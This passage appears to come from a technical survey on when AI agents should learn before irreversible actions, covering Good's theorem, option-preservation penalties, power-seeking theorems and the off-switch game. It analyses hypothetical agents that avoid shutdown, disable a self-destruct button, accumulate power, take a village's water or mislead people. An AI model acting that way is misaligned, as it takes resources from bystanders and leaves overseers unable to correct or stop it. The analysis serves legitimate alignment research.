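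This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which applies to agents who are certain that they will maximise expected utility after they learn. Rita may learn that she should do something other than maximise expected utility. The oracle might persuade her to pass, which would be a loss of 16 by the standards of expected utility.

Russell's repair is to score an option by each theory only in the cases where that theory is correct, then average the results. If expected utility is correct, asking leads to the gamble, which scores 48 on that theory. If risk-weighted utility is correct, asking leads to passing, which scores 32 on that theory. The average is 40, so Rita should ask. The reasoning is that she doesn't need to consider how her choices would score on expected utility if expected utility is false.

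The same problem arises in the farm example. Suppose the agent used both candidate rewards to score every option in every case, whatever its designers' answer. An agent that asks will clear with probability 0.7, so asking would score 0.7 × 10 = 7 under the crop reward and 0.7 × (−20) = −14 under the flower reward, for a weighted average of 0.7. Clearing at once scores 1, so the agent would refuse to ask even if the answer were free and immediate. The conditional method applies each reward only in the cases where the answer confirms it, which makes asking worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The farm calculations have used this method throughout, and the case for waiting depends on it.

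Russell proves that this structure is unavoidable, given some technical conditions. An agent will always welcome a complete answer about which normative theory is right only if the agent combines the theories' conditional verdicts and gives every theory it takes seriously at least enough weight to break ties. If the agent also welcomes partial answers, it must rank options by a sum with one term for each theory. The theories need only rank the options, but the agent decides how much they count against each other when it chooses the numbers to add.

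### When knowing the theory conflicts with knowing the facts

The repair has an awkward consequence in Rico's case. Like Rita, Rico is unsure whether expected utility or risk-weighted utility is the right theory, and he uses Russell's conditional scores. He can pass and keep 23, or take a gamble on two fair coins whose outcomes also depend on which theory is right. If expected utility is right, he gets 23 however the coins land. If risk-weighted utility is right, he gets 96 for two heads, 0 for heads then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails.

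| | Score if expected utility is right | Score if risk-weighted utility is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 23 | 23 |
| Gamble, before either coin lands | 23 | 22 |
| Gamble, after the first coin lands heads | 23 | 24 |
| Gamble, after the first coin lands tails | 23 | 32 |

Before he knows anything, Rico should pass. If someone offers to tell him how the first coin landed, he knows he will gamble whichever answer he gets. Hearing the answer amounts to gambling, which he thinks is worse than passing, so he should refuse to hear it.

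The right-hand column shows that an agent certain of risk-weighted utility would refuse too. Rico refuses even though he only suspects that the theory may be right. Russell concludes that nobody who takes this kind of risk aversion seriously can consistently welcome both all normative information and all empirical information, and says he does not know which to give up. Rico's difficulty arises partly because he cannot commit himself to passing. If he could, hearing about the coin would do him no harm.

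The farm agent does not have this problem, because its candidate rewards disagree only about what outcomes are worth, and it maximises expected value under both. Russell notes that his argument allows an agent to value facts and this kind of normative information together. An agent that counts every loss double also avoids the problem. Its utilities are different, but it still averages them by their probabilities, so Good's theorem applies. The conflict arises only for an agent that is unsure whether averaging is the right way to treat risk.

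### Other reasons to refuse free information

An agent may doubt that it will use the evidence properly. Looking for the fence is worth 5.1 to the farm agent if it clears only when it sees no fence. If it got the evidence backwards and cleared only when it saw a fence, looking would be worth −4.1. Clearing without looking is worth 1, so the agent should not look if it thinks it has more than about a 45% chance of getting the evidence backwards. MacAskill and colleagues assume in their formula that the agent is perfectly rational and acts on its own conclusions, but they concede that people probably often change their views too much in response to new moral considerations. If the foundation's leader always acted on the conclusions of the philosophical literature, and those conclusions were right only 70% of the time, consulting it would lose the equivalent of 3,800 years of healthy life on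 average.

Agents with imprecise probabilities can also have reason to refuse information. London and Mohseni cite work by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld on failures of this kind. Suppose the farm agent gives the flower hypothesis a probability of exactly 0.3, and a neighbour offers to say what the designers want. The neighbour either always tells the truth or always lies, and the agent has no idea which, so it allows every probability of honesty from 0 to 1. After either answer, the probability that the designers want flowers could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent judges each option by its lowest expected value within that range, it will refuse to clear and get 0. Before it listens, clearing has an expected value of +1 whether or not the neighbour is honest, so the agent does better not to listen.

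Good's theorem can also fail when the probabilities of states depend on the agent's choice. In a version of Newcomb's problem, an open box contains 1, and a very reliable predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An agent that treats its choice as evidence takes only the closed box and expects about 10. If it looked inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. The predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so the agent refuses to look because it would expect only about 1. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would take both boxes anyway, so it would lose nothing by looking.

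These failures bear on whether a machine should let a better-informed person overrule it. An agent has none of these reasons to refuse if it has precise probabilities, maximises expected utility, trusts its future reasoning and faces a world that doesn't respond to its choices.

### Public information and irreversible collapse

Other people can also respond to information, and London and Mohseni cite Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 demonstration that this can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two farmers who dislike risk know that one of their fields will flood, but not which. Both would agree to share the surviving harvest. If a public forecast names the field before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse to share, so both would vote in advance against having the forecast.

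London and Mohseni prove a more encouraging result about refining options in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Refinement may reveal an option that both players prefer, as when a baker who wants an orange's rind and an arborist who wants its seeds find that they can share it. But the theorem is about the players' combined payoff in the best equilibrium, so it does not show that the player who refines an option will gain. The proof also assumes that changes that help one player don't tend to harm the other.

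Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, makes a claim that, if correct, would be much more damaging to the case for learning before irreversible actions. The paper studies games in which players receive signals about a hidden state and certain actions cause permanent collapse. Kirk argues that more precise signals make collapse more likely, so players should choose to be less well informed.

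A bank run shows how this could happen. Suppose depositors withdraw their money whenever they think the probability that their bank is sound is below 60%, and a mass withdrawal destroys the bank. If they start at 70% and learn nothing more, the bank survives. If a perfectly accurate report is then published, there is a 30% chance that it is bad and the bank collapses. If they start at 50% instead, the bank is certain to collapse without a report but has a 50% chance of surviving with one. An accurate report therefore lowers the bank's chance of survival when depositors start above the threshold and raises it when they start below.

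Kirk's general argument does not allow for the second possibility. According to this argument, the chance of survival is a concave function of belief around the threshold (its graph bends downwards), so spreading beliefs out always lowers the average chance of survival. But a sudden drop at a threshold is not concave. In the proof, the slope of the graph increases at the threshold, which makes the graph convex there and implies the opposite conclusion.

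Kirk constructs a game to show that transparency can rule out every safe equilibrium, but it doesn't show this either. Two players each choose to continue or withdraw, and if either withdraws, the game ends and both get nothing. Continuing gives a positive payoff in one state and zero in the other, so neither player ever gains by withdrawing. Both can therefore continue forever in equilibrium, even with perfect signals, and the collapse never happens. In a related example, Kirk's formula for the probability of collapse approaches 0 as the noise disappears, not 1 as Kirk calculates.

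The remaining point, which the bank illustrates, depends on two assumptions. First, Kirk measures the probability of survival under a fixed strategy, whereas Good's theorem is about the utility of an agent that chooses its best action again after each piece of evidence. Second, the information is public, so it changes what other people do, and no player can privately obtain a better signal. Neither assumption has much to do with irreversibility, and Hirshleifer's result doesn't require a collapse.

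Kirk also applies the argument to a single decision maker, a colonial power that chooses how heavily to tax a colony without knowing how close the colony is to revolt. The claim conflicts with Good's theorem if the ruler chooses the best policy for the information it has. A ruler with a precise estimate could add random noise to it and act as it would have on a less precise one, so precision can't make its best policy worse. If better estimates led the ruler to provoke more revolts and left it worse off, it should change its tax policy and keep the estimates.

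## An agent that will learn its true reward later

So far the farm agent has known when its evidence would arrive. In practice, designers might notice a mistake in a reward signal next week or in ten years. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models an agent that will learn its true reward at a random time. The paper derives exactly how much keeping options open is worth to this agent. The result also raises a problem for the case for caution, because the quantity the agent should preserve is a measure of its own power.

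### The delayed specification game

The game's two players are a designer, who knows the true reward, and an assistant, who knows only the probability of each candidate reward. Only the assistant's actions affect the world. At a random time, the designer announces the whole true reward function, and from then on the assistant pursues it as well as it can. Turner and colleagues assume that the assistant learns nothing about the reward before the announcement and cannot affect when it comes. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where many likely trips would be easy to start, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

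What the assistant should do after the announcement is clear, so the problem is how it should act beforehand. Let t be the period in which the announcement comes, and sᵢ the state in period i. If the true reward is R, the assistant collects R in every period before t. From period t onwards it gets the attainable value of the state it is in, written V(sₜ; R). Its total is

Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ γⁱ R(sᵢ) + γᵗ V(sₜ; R)

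The next step is to average this over the candidate rewards. Before the announcement, nothing the assistant sees depends on which candidate is true. The first part therefore averages to the mean reward M, just as in the mean-reward equivalence. The second part does not reduce to the mean reward, because the assistant picks its later actions after it has learned R. Its average is a new quantity, the average attainable value:

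A(s) = Σᵣ P(R) · V(s; R)

The value of a policy is therefore

E[ Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ γⁱ M(sᵢ) + γᵗ A(sₜ) ]

This is the paper's main theorem in slightly different notation. Until the designer tells the assistant its true reward, the assistant should weigh the mean reward it collects now against the average attainable value of the state it will be in when it learns. If the designer never tells it, the assistant should just maximise the mean reward. If the mean reward is the same in every state, only the average attainable value matters.

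Suppose the agent on the farm decides at the start of each period whether to clear, and its designers may speak at the end.

| State during the period | Mean reward, M | Average attainable value, A |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 0 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3 |
| Crops | 0.1 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |

The crop hypothesis contributes 9 rather than 10 in the first row because an agent that still has its meadow at the end of this period can't have crops until the next.

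### A fixed chance of learning in each period

The formula is simpler if the designer has the same chance p of speaking in every period. Turner and colleagues justify this assumption by supposing that the assistant knows only the average wait. Of all the distributions with that average, the one with a constant chance per period adds the least information.

The assistant reaches period i without having heard anything with probability (1 − p)ⁱ. In that period it has a chance 1 − p of collecting only the mean reward, and a chance p of hearing the truth and getting the average attainable value. A policy is therefore worth

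E[ Σᵢ [(1 − p)γ]ⁱ × [ (1 − p) · M(sᵢ) + p · A(sᵢ) ] ]

Dividing everything by 1 − p doesn't change which policy is best. Until it hears, the assistant can act as if each state paid a known reward of

M(s) + p/(1 − p) × A(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. This is an ordinary decision problem with no hidden information, which is far easier to solve than planning under uncertainty in general.

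We can turn the second term into a penalty by subtracting the average attainable value the assistant would have had if it had done nothing from the start. The result has the same form as the attainable utility penalty, with p/(1 − p) in place of λ. The baseline caused a lot of trouble for impact penalties, but here it can't affect the choice of policy because the subtracted amount is the same whatever the assistant does.

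The weight p/(1 − p) is the odds that the designer speaks in a given period. It is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 1 when p is 50%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. An assistant that expects to hear soon should therefore put a high priority on keeping its options open, because it will soon be able to use them. As p approaches 0, so does the weight, and the assistant goes back to maximising the mean reward. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, mistakenly states that the weight grows without limit as p approaches 0, and Turner wrongly infers that an agent should be more conservative the later it expects correction.

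### How long the farm agent should wait

If the agent leaves the meadow standing until its designers speak, its expected value is

6.3p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

Clearing now is worth 1 for every value of p.

| Chance of hearing in each period | Average wait in periods | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.58 |
| 1.85% | 54 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.17 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.73 |
| 100% | 1 | 6.30 |

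The agent should wait if p is above about 1.85%. Waiting one more period gives up a mean reward of 0.1 but gives the agent a chance p of learning its true reward in time to use that information. The information would then be worth 5.4, the quasi-option value calculated earlier, so waiting is better when 5.4p is greater than 0.1.

An agent that expected its answer on a fixed date would wait at most 18 periods, but this agent should accept an average wait of almost 54. Discounting explains the difference, because an early answer is worth a great deal, while one that arrives after 200 periods is worth almost nothing but never less than zero. Even with an average wait of 54 periods, the agent has about a 29% chance of getting its answer within the first 18.

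The weight on lost options at the threshold is only 0.019. Attainable utility preservation needed a weight above 17 to save the same meadow, partly because that agent was penalized once, while here the lost options count against the agent in every period until it learns its true reward.

A constant p also means that an agent that has waited for 60 periods in silence is in the same position as it was at the start, so it should keep waiting. This is reasonable only if the agent is sure of p. Suppose instead that it thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or zero. Each silent period makes zero more probable, and after 15 of them the chance of hearing in the next period has fallen below 1.85%, so the agent should clear.

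### Tests in two small worlds

Turner and colleagues used their game to compare an agent trained with attainable utility preservation with an ordinary agent that maximised the reward signal. They tested both in two gridworlds, one with the box that can get stuck in a corner and the other with a person who paced back and forth across the agent's route. Each agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true reward. Its score was the true reward it collected in those steps plus the discounted attainable value of the state it had reached.

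They first drew 1,000 true rewards at random, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1.

| World | Rewards on which the option-preserving agent scored higher | Average advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 780 of 1,000 | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Pacing person | 493 of 1,000 | 1.22 | −0.03 |

For scale, a constant reward of 1 is worth 250 at the discount factor Turner and colleagues used. Preserving options helped with most random goals in the first world. In the second, it helped with no more than about half, although the gains were sometimes large. They say they are unsure why the results differ between the two worlds.

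They then used the reward they had in mind when they built the worlds, which pays 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. The option-preserving agent led the ordinary agent by 472 in the box world and 495 in the other. It also left its designers a good deal of room to be wrong about the reward, since it trailed by only 2 and 20 when they reversed the reward's sign.

These results support attainable utility preservation more than they support the theorem, because none of the agents followed the policy that solves the game. But even the support for attainable utility preservation is limited, because Turner and colleagues got the same behaviour from a penalty without the absolute value, which, as written, penalises gains in attainable value and rewards losses. Experiments in worlds this simple can't show which feature of the penalty made the agent careful.

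### Preparing for unknown tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had earlier reached a similar formula in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) from a different assumption, that an agent will receive a second task in the same environment after it finishes the first. For example, it might have to put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it broke the vase on its way across the room. Since nobody knows what the second task will be, they treat every state as an equally likely goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by the number of steps it takes. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe this method as roughly a special case of their own theorem.

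On the farm, the two possible goals are a meadow and a field of crops. An agent with a standing meadow already meets the first goal and can meet the second one period later, so the average value is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. After it clears the meadow, the average is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The loss of 0.45 is the same whether the agent thinks there is a 30% or a 3% chance that its designers want flowers. The designers don't have to list candidate rewards, but the agent can't weigh them by likelihood or importance.

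Another drawback of equal weights is that they can lead the agent to prevent changes it didn't cause. Suppose the meadow will turn into woodland unless somebody mows it. "Have a meadow" is one of the agent's possible future goals, so the agent has a reason to mow even if its current task has nothing to do with the field. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive and analyse it in a world with two states, where the first permanently changes into the second if the agent does nothing. At γ = 0.9, an agent with no current task will resist the change unless it thinks the second state is at least ten times as likely as the first to be its next goal.

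Their remedy is to compare the agent's state with the inaction baseline. In a world without chance events, the agent gets credit for a future task only up to the value it could have achieved from the baseline state. They tested the method on the sushi, vase and box problems and on two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

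| Added reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Two-coin puzzle | Three-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with comparison, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with comparison, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

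Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state fails in the coin puzzles for the same reason as in the box test. A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent can't get back to that state. The exact version of the future-tasks method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. The neural network that approximates it handled that puzzle but made more mistakes.

Whether interference is a mistake depends on what the designers probably want. An agent whose candidate rewards included the diner's meal would expect to lose reward by taking the sushi, so it would leave the sushi alone even without the comparison. The comparison is necessary because equal weights on every state carry no information about meals. But the comparison can also stop an agent from protecting something valuable. With it, the farm agent would give up nothing for a wall that the meadow needs to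 survive, although the wall is worth up to 5.3, because the meadow would also have been lost if the agent had done nothing.

### Starting a plan and pausing before the irreversible step

A penalty on lost options usually applies to a whole plan. Suppose the farm agent must spend one period fetching a plough before it can clear the meadow. An agent that expects a large penalty for ploughing has no reason to fetch the plough, so it waits. If its designers then ask for crops, it has wasted a period.

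Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to fetch the plough and stop at the gate. They make two changes to attainable utility preservation. They count only decreases in what the agent can achieve, averaged over the candidate rewards. They also leave the penalty out of the agent's planning and apply it only when the agent picks its next action:

choose the action a that maximises Q(s, a) − λ × Impact(s, a)

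Impact(s, a) = Σᵣ P(R) · max( Q(s, ∅; R) − Q(s, a; R), 0 )

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action and then continuing with the unpenalised plan, and ∅ again means doing nothing. Fetching the plough removes no options, so its impact is 0. At the gate, clearing has an impact of 0.3 × 20 = 6. With λ = 1 it scores 1 − 6 = −5, while doing nothing scores 0.9, so the agent stops. If the designers speak at the end of the first period, an agent that has the plough ready can expect 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, compared with 0.81 × 7 = 5.67 for one that waited in the shed.

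This rule has a drawback, because the agent plans as though it will not stop. If hiring the plough costs 0.5, the plan appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent hires it and then refuses to use it. The money is well spent if the designers are about to speak and wasted if they never do. An agent that solved the delayed specification game would take this into account. Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose a simpler rule because the existing methods for planning under reward uncertainty required a lot of computation and worked only in environments where preserving options didn't matter.

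Where the agent should stop depends on which candidate rewards it considers plausible. In the researchers' cooking test, an agent can turn flour into dough, and then turn the dough into cake or avocado toast. It can also make pasta, but only directly from flour. If one source of information favours cake and another favours toast, the agent should make the dough and then stop. If both sources could be wrong and the person might want pasta, it should keep the flour. The researchers built one method of combining the sources that makes the dough and another that keeps the flour. They found no method that could do the right thing in both cases, since the two cases can start from identical information. Two of their better methods also occasionally did nothing when they should have made dough.

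Starting a plan can provide information as well as save time. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* covers cases where the quality of a decision maker's observations depends on its location. The best move can then be to head towards an uncertain reward just to learn about it, even if it currently looks slightly worse than the alternative. The assistant in the delayed specification game never has this reason to act, because its actions don't affect what it learns.

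### The same quantity is the agent's power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by taking the average attainable value, removing the reward for the current period, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescaling the rest to an amount per period:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × [ A(s) − M(s) ]

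Given its two candidate rewards, the farm agent has a power of 0.7 while the meadow stands and 0.1 once the meadow is cleared. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli state their main theorem in terms of power. So, apart from the rescaling, the term that protects the meadow is the agent's own power.

The 2019 paper is about agents that are certain of their reward. It proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, an agent might have to choose between a door to one room and a door to two rooms, and then stay for ever in the best room it can reach. Three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways, and the best room is behind the second door in four of them. In the general proof, whenever a reward function favours the smaller set of outcomes, swapping some of its rewards gives one that favours the larger set. Shutdown leaves an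 agent in a single state for ever, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent cares about its long-run average reward. The paper also conjectures that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

"Most" in the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers choose rewards deliberately, so the theorem is weak evidence about what any particular system will do. The delayed specification game doesn't rely on such counting. An agent that follows the game's formula has its own power as a term in its objective, weighted by p/(1 − p), because it is uncertain about its reward.

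The agent has a reason to avoid actions that lower its average attainable value. Many irreversible actions lower it, but some raise it, so this reason doesn't apply to every irreversible action.

Suppose a stream runs past the farm to a village. During this period only, the agent can divert the stream onto its own land for good, at a loss of 2 in reward. Once the agent knows what its designers want, the water will add 3 to the value of the field, because crops and wildflowers both grow better with it. Neither candidate reward mentions the village. If the designers are certain to speak at the end of this period, the agent's prospects are

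without the stream: 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 6.3

with the stream: 0.9 × (0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3) − 2 = 7

The agent should take the stream. If the designers tell it its true reward with probability p in each period, this holds whenever p is above about 22%. Below that, the water would on average come into use too late to make up for the loss. The prospect of learning its true reward leads the agent to spare the meadow, but when p is high enough it also leads the agent to take the village's water.

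The mathematics is correct, and diverting the stream would serve the designers well if they cared only about the field. The recommendation goes wrong when the candidate rewards leave out something that matters. Diverting the stream gains the agent only 0.7, so it would leave the stream alone if it gave even a 4% chance to a candidate that counts the village's loss as −20. But the agent needs protection against irreversible mistakes because its designers forget things, and they may well have forgotten the village too. Replacing the candidates with randomly drawn rewards makes this worse, because those rewards measure how much the agent can do, not what it takes from other people.

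Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn about the game's assumption that the agent can't affect when it learns. In a world it shares with its designers, an agent that gathers power might prevent them from correcting it, or might wander so far that they can no longer reach it. An agent that understood this and wanted to know its true reward would sometimes have a reason to hold back and stay within their reach. Suppose p is 50% at home. Waiting is then worth 5.73 without the stream and 6.18 with it. If working on the stream took the agent out of reach and p fell to 20%, taking the stream would be worth only 4.43. The formula includes this reason to hold back only if somebody models how p depends on what the agent does.

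### Whose options to preserve

One reply is to count only losses. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do this, and the comparison in the future-tasks method does the same in effect. The farm agent would then get no credit for the extra 3 from the water, so it would have no reason to give up 2 for it.

But an agent that counts only losses also turns down good investments. In the earlier example, it would refuse to build a barn for 1 even though it expected the barn to add 1.62. The village isn't safe either, because the agent still counts only its own losses and would divert the stream for even a small immediate reward. The earlier gridworld tests also showed that an agent penalised only for losses has no reason to leave its off switch alone.

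Measuring other people's options directly seems better. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that adds to its own reward an estimate of how well others will be able to do in the state it leaves behind, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". The agent doesn't need to know who the others are, but it needs a probability distribution over how much they can achieve from each state. One version counts only harm, by giving no credit for leaving anyone better off than they were at the start. Another considers only the person who would be worst off. In one example, workers share a toolshed, and a considerate agent has a reason to return a tool when it has finished with it instead of carrying it for the rest of its shift.

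If the stream is worth 5 to the village, the farm agent would leave it alone with any caring coefficient above 0.14. Somebody has to choose that coefficient and decide how the village's 5 compares with the agent's 0.7, which is the common-scale problem again.

An assistant that protects only one person's options can also reduce a bystander's, even when none of its goals concern the bystander. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase a user's "empowerment", a measure of how strongly a person's actions influence what happens later. The user and a bystander shared gridworlds where the assistant could move boxes. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than a reference assistant did in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and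 the results varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. The user and bystander were simulated and never adapted to the assistant, so these percentages don't predict how often real people would lose influence.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its agent's whole objective is to preserve and increase people's power, and it doesn't try to learn what they want. For each goal a person might have, the agent estimates the probability that the person will achieve it, discounted for delay. It then squares these numbers, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever one of k goals they choose, without delay, has log₂ k bits of power. The designers of the farm have a little under one bit while they can still choose between meadow and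 crops, and none after the agent clears the land.

The agent then combines everyone's power in a way that strongly favours those who have least. At one setting, if four people each have one bit of power, no gain to three of them can make up for the fourth losing that bit. Such an agent would have a strong reason to let the village keep its stream.

Heitzig and Potham also derive a reason for an agent to ask before carrying out an irreversible order. The order may have been a slip, and once the agent has carried it out, the person can no longer change their mind. In their example, where a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent should ask for one confirmation. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they wanted from about 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly because it adds delay and another chance of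 a slip. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a similar objective and lists avoiding irreversible changes among the behaviours that objective should encourage.

Because this agent treats all possible goals alike, it would protect options that nobody wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could instead weight each goal by its probability and update those weights as it learns. The resulting measure would resemble the average attainable value in the delayed specification game, but it would measure what people can achieve instead of what the agent can.

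An agent that uses a measure of human power as its goal still has a reason to protect itself, because people can do more with its help than without it. In a simple model with two buttons, Heitzig and Potham find that the agent would usually leave a pause button working, because a pause is temporary, but would disable a button that destroys it. They also expect that the agent might gain power by accident, for example by making discoveries only it can understand, and that it might mislead people about each other when false beliefs would help them cooperate.

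## Deferring to someone who knows better: the off-switch game

So far the farm agent has waited for its designers to speak. It could also show them its plan to clear the meadow and let them stop it. Asking first seems well suited to an irreversible action, because the agent gets its answer before the damage is done. But the agent has to be willing to ask and to leave its designers able to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to find out when an agent that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to do both.

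### Act, switch off, or propose and wait

A robot is considering one action, which would be worth U to a person. She knows U but can't write her values as a reward function, and the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's goal is to maximize value for her. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch or bypassing her in some other way. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the robot off.

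| Robot's choice | If she would refuse | If she would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

Suppose she is rational, in the sense that she approves exactly when U is at least 0. Proposing then gives her whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot's three options are worth

acting: E[U]

switching off: 0

proposing: E[max(U, 0)]

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either one, so its average is at least as high as the value of either alternative. If the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, the larger of the two sometimes exceeds U and sometimes exceeds 0, so proposing is strictly better than both alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this theorem to the result that free information never hurts, with the person's decision as the information.

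Let G be the expected gain from the action, the probability that it is good times its average value when it is. Let L be the expected loss, calculated the same way for the cases where it is bad. Acting is worth G − L and proposing is worth G, so proposing is worth L more than acting and G more than switching off. On the farm, G is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and L is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If the designers answer immediately, proposing is worth 7 and clearing without asking is worth 1.

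The game lasts one round, so every action in it is final. It therefore models clearing the meadow fairly well, but it is a poor model of decisions that the designers could revisit.

The robot accepts being switched off because it takes a person's refusal as evidence that the action is bad. If lightning rather than a person might hit the switch, proposing the action would mean taking it with some fixed probability, which is never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also treats human interference as a credible signal, and argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to disobeying an order that expresses them. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing from the signal, so it gains nothing by deferring to a rational person and loses by deferring to one who might make a mistake.

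### The hotel booking

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it in his book *Human Compatible* with an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells the example with an AI assistant, Rob, and a person, Alice. The hotel is expensive, and Rob thinks its value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. There is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

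Neth also considers a more confident Rob, who thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Deferring is still strictly better, as the theorem requires, but only by 0.5. If being asked bothered Alice by more than 0.5, Rob should book without asking.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Suppose Rob mishears Alice with probability e, whichever answer she gives. A good booking then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

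(1 − e) × G − e × L

This is more than G − L, the value of acting, as long as e is less than L / (G + L).

| Case | G | L | Acting | Deferring without errors | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel, −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Clearing the meadow | 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 46% |

The first Rob should keep asking even over a very bad telephone line, but the second should stop asking when he mishears more than about one answer in eighty.

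The two kinds of error needn't be equally common. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of deferring for any belief about U and for separate error rates. If the person refuses a good action with probability m and approves a bad one with probability n, deferring is better than acting when

m × G < (1 − n) × L

For the confident Rob, G is 81 times as large as L, so whether he should defer to Alice depends mainly on how often she wrongly refuses a hotel. If she never refuses one she would like, he should defer to her even if she approves nine in ten of the hotels she would hate. If she refuses 2% of the hotels she would like, he should not defer to her even if she refuses every hotel she would hate.

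Irreversibility raises L. Suppose the designers could restore a wrongly cleared meadow, so the mistake would lose 3 in total instead of 20. L would drop from 6 to 0.9, and the farm agent should stop asking at an error rate of 11% instead of 46%. An agent that correctly estimates how much it could destroy therefore has a stronger reason to defer before irreversible actions, and should defer even to people who are often wrong.

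Equal error rates are a crude assumption, since people make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisy-choice model, in which the person approves with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to 0, she is almost perfectly rational, and as β grows, her choice approaches a coin toss. If the farm's designers have a β of 10, they approve clearing 73% of the time when they want crops and 12% of the time when they want flowers, so proposing is worth 4.4. Proposing remains better than clearing at once until β reaches about 95, when the designers approve clearing 53% of the time if they want crops and 45% of the time if they want flowers.

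For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer exactly. They use an identity for normal distributions: the average of U × π(U) equals the average of U times the average of π(U), plus σ² times the average slope of π. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is then

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

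The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss. It is large when the robot is very unsure and she becomes much more likely to approve as the action gets better. If she were less likely to approve better actions, the robot should never defer. Their example of an overseer who fails the test is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler would press the off switch for reasons that have little to do with the driving.

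Designers can't fix this by making the robot as doubtful as possible. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot serves unknown customers, each of whom provides a noisy estimate of U. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. Extra doubt makes it more willing to defer, but it also gives too little weight to the customer's estimate and so proposes worse actions. It loses more value when it has more actions to choose from.

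### Neth's two objections

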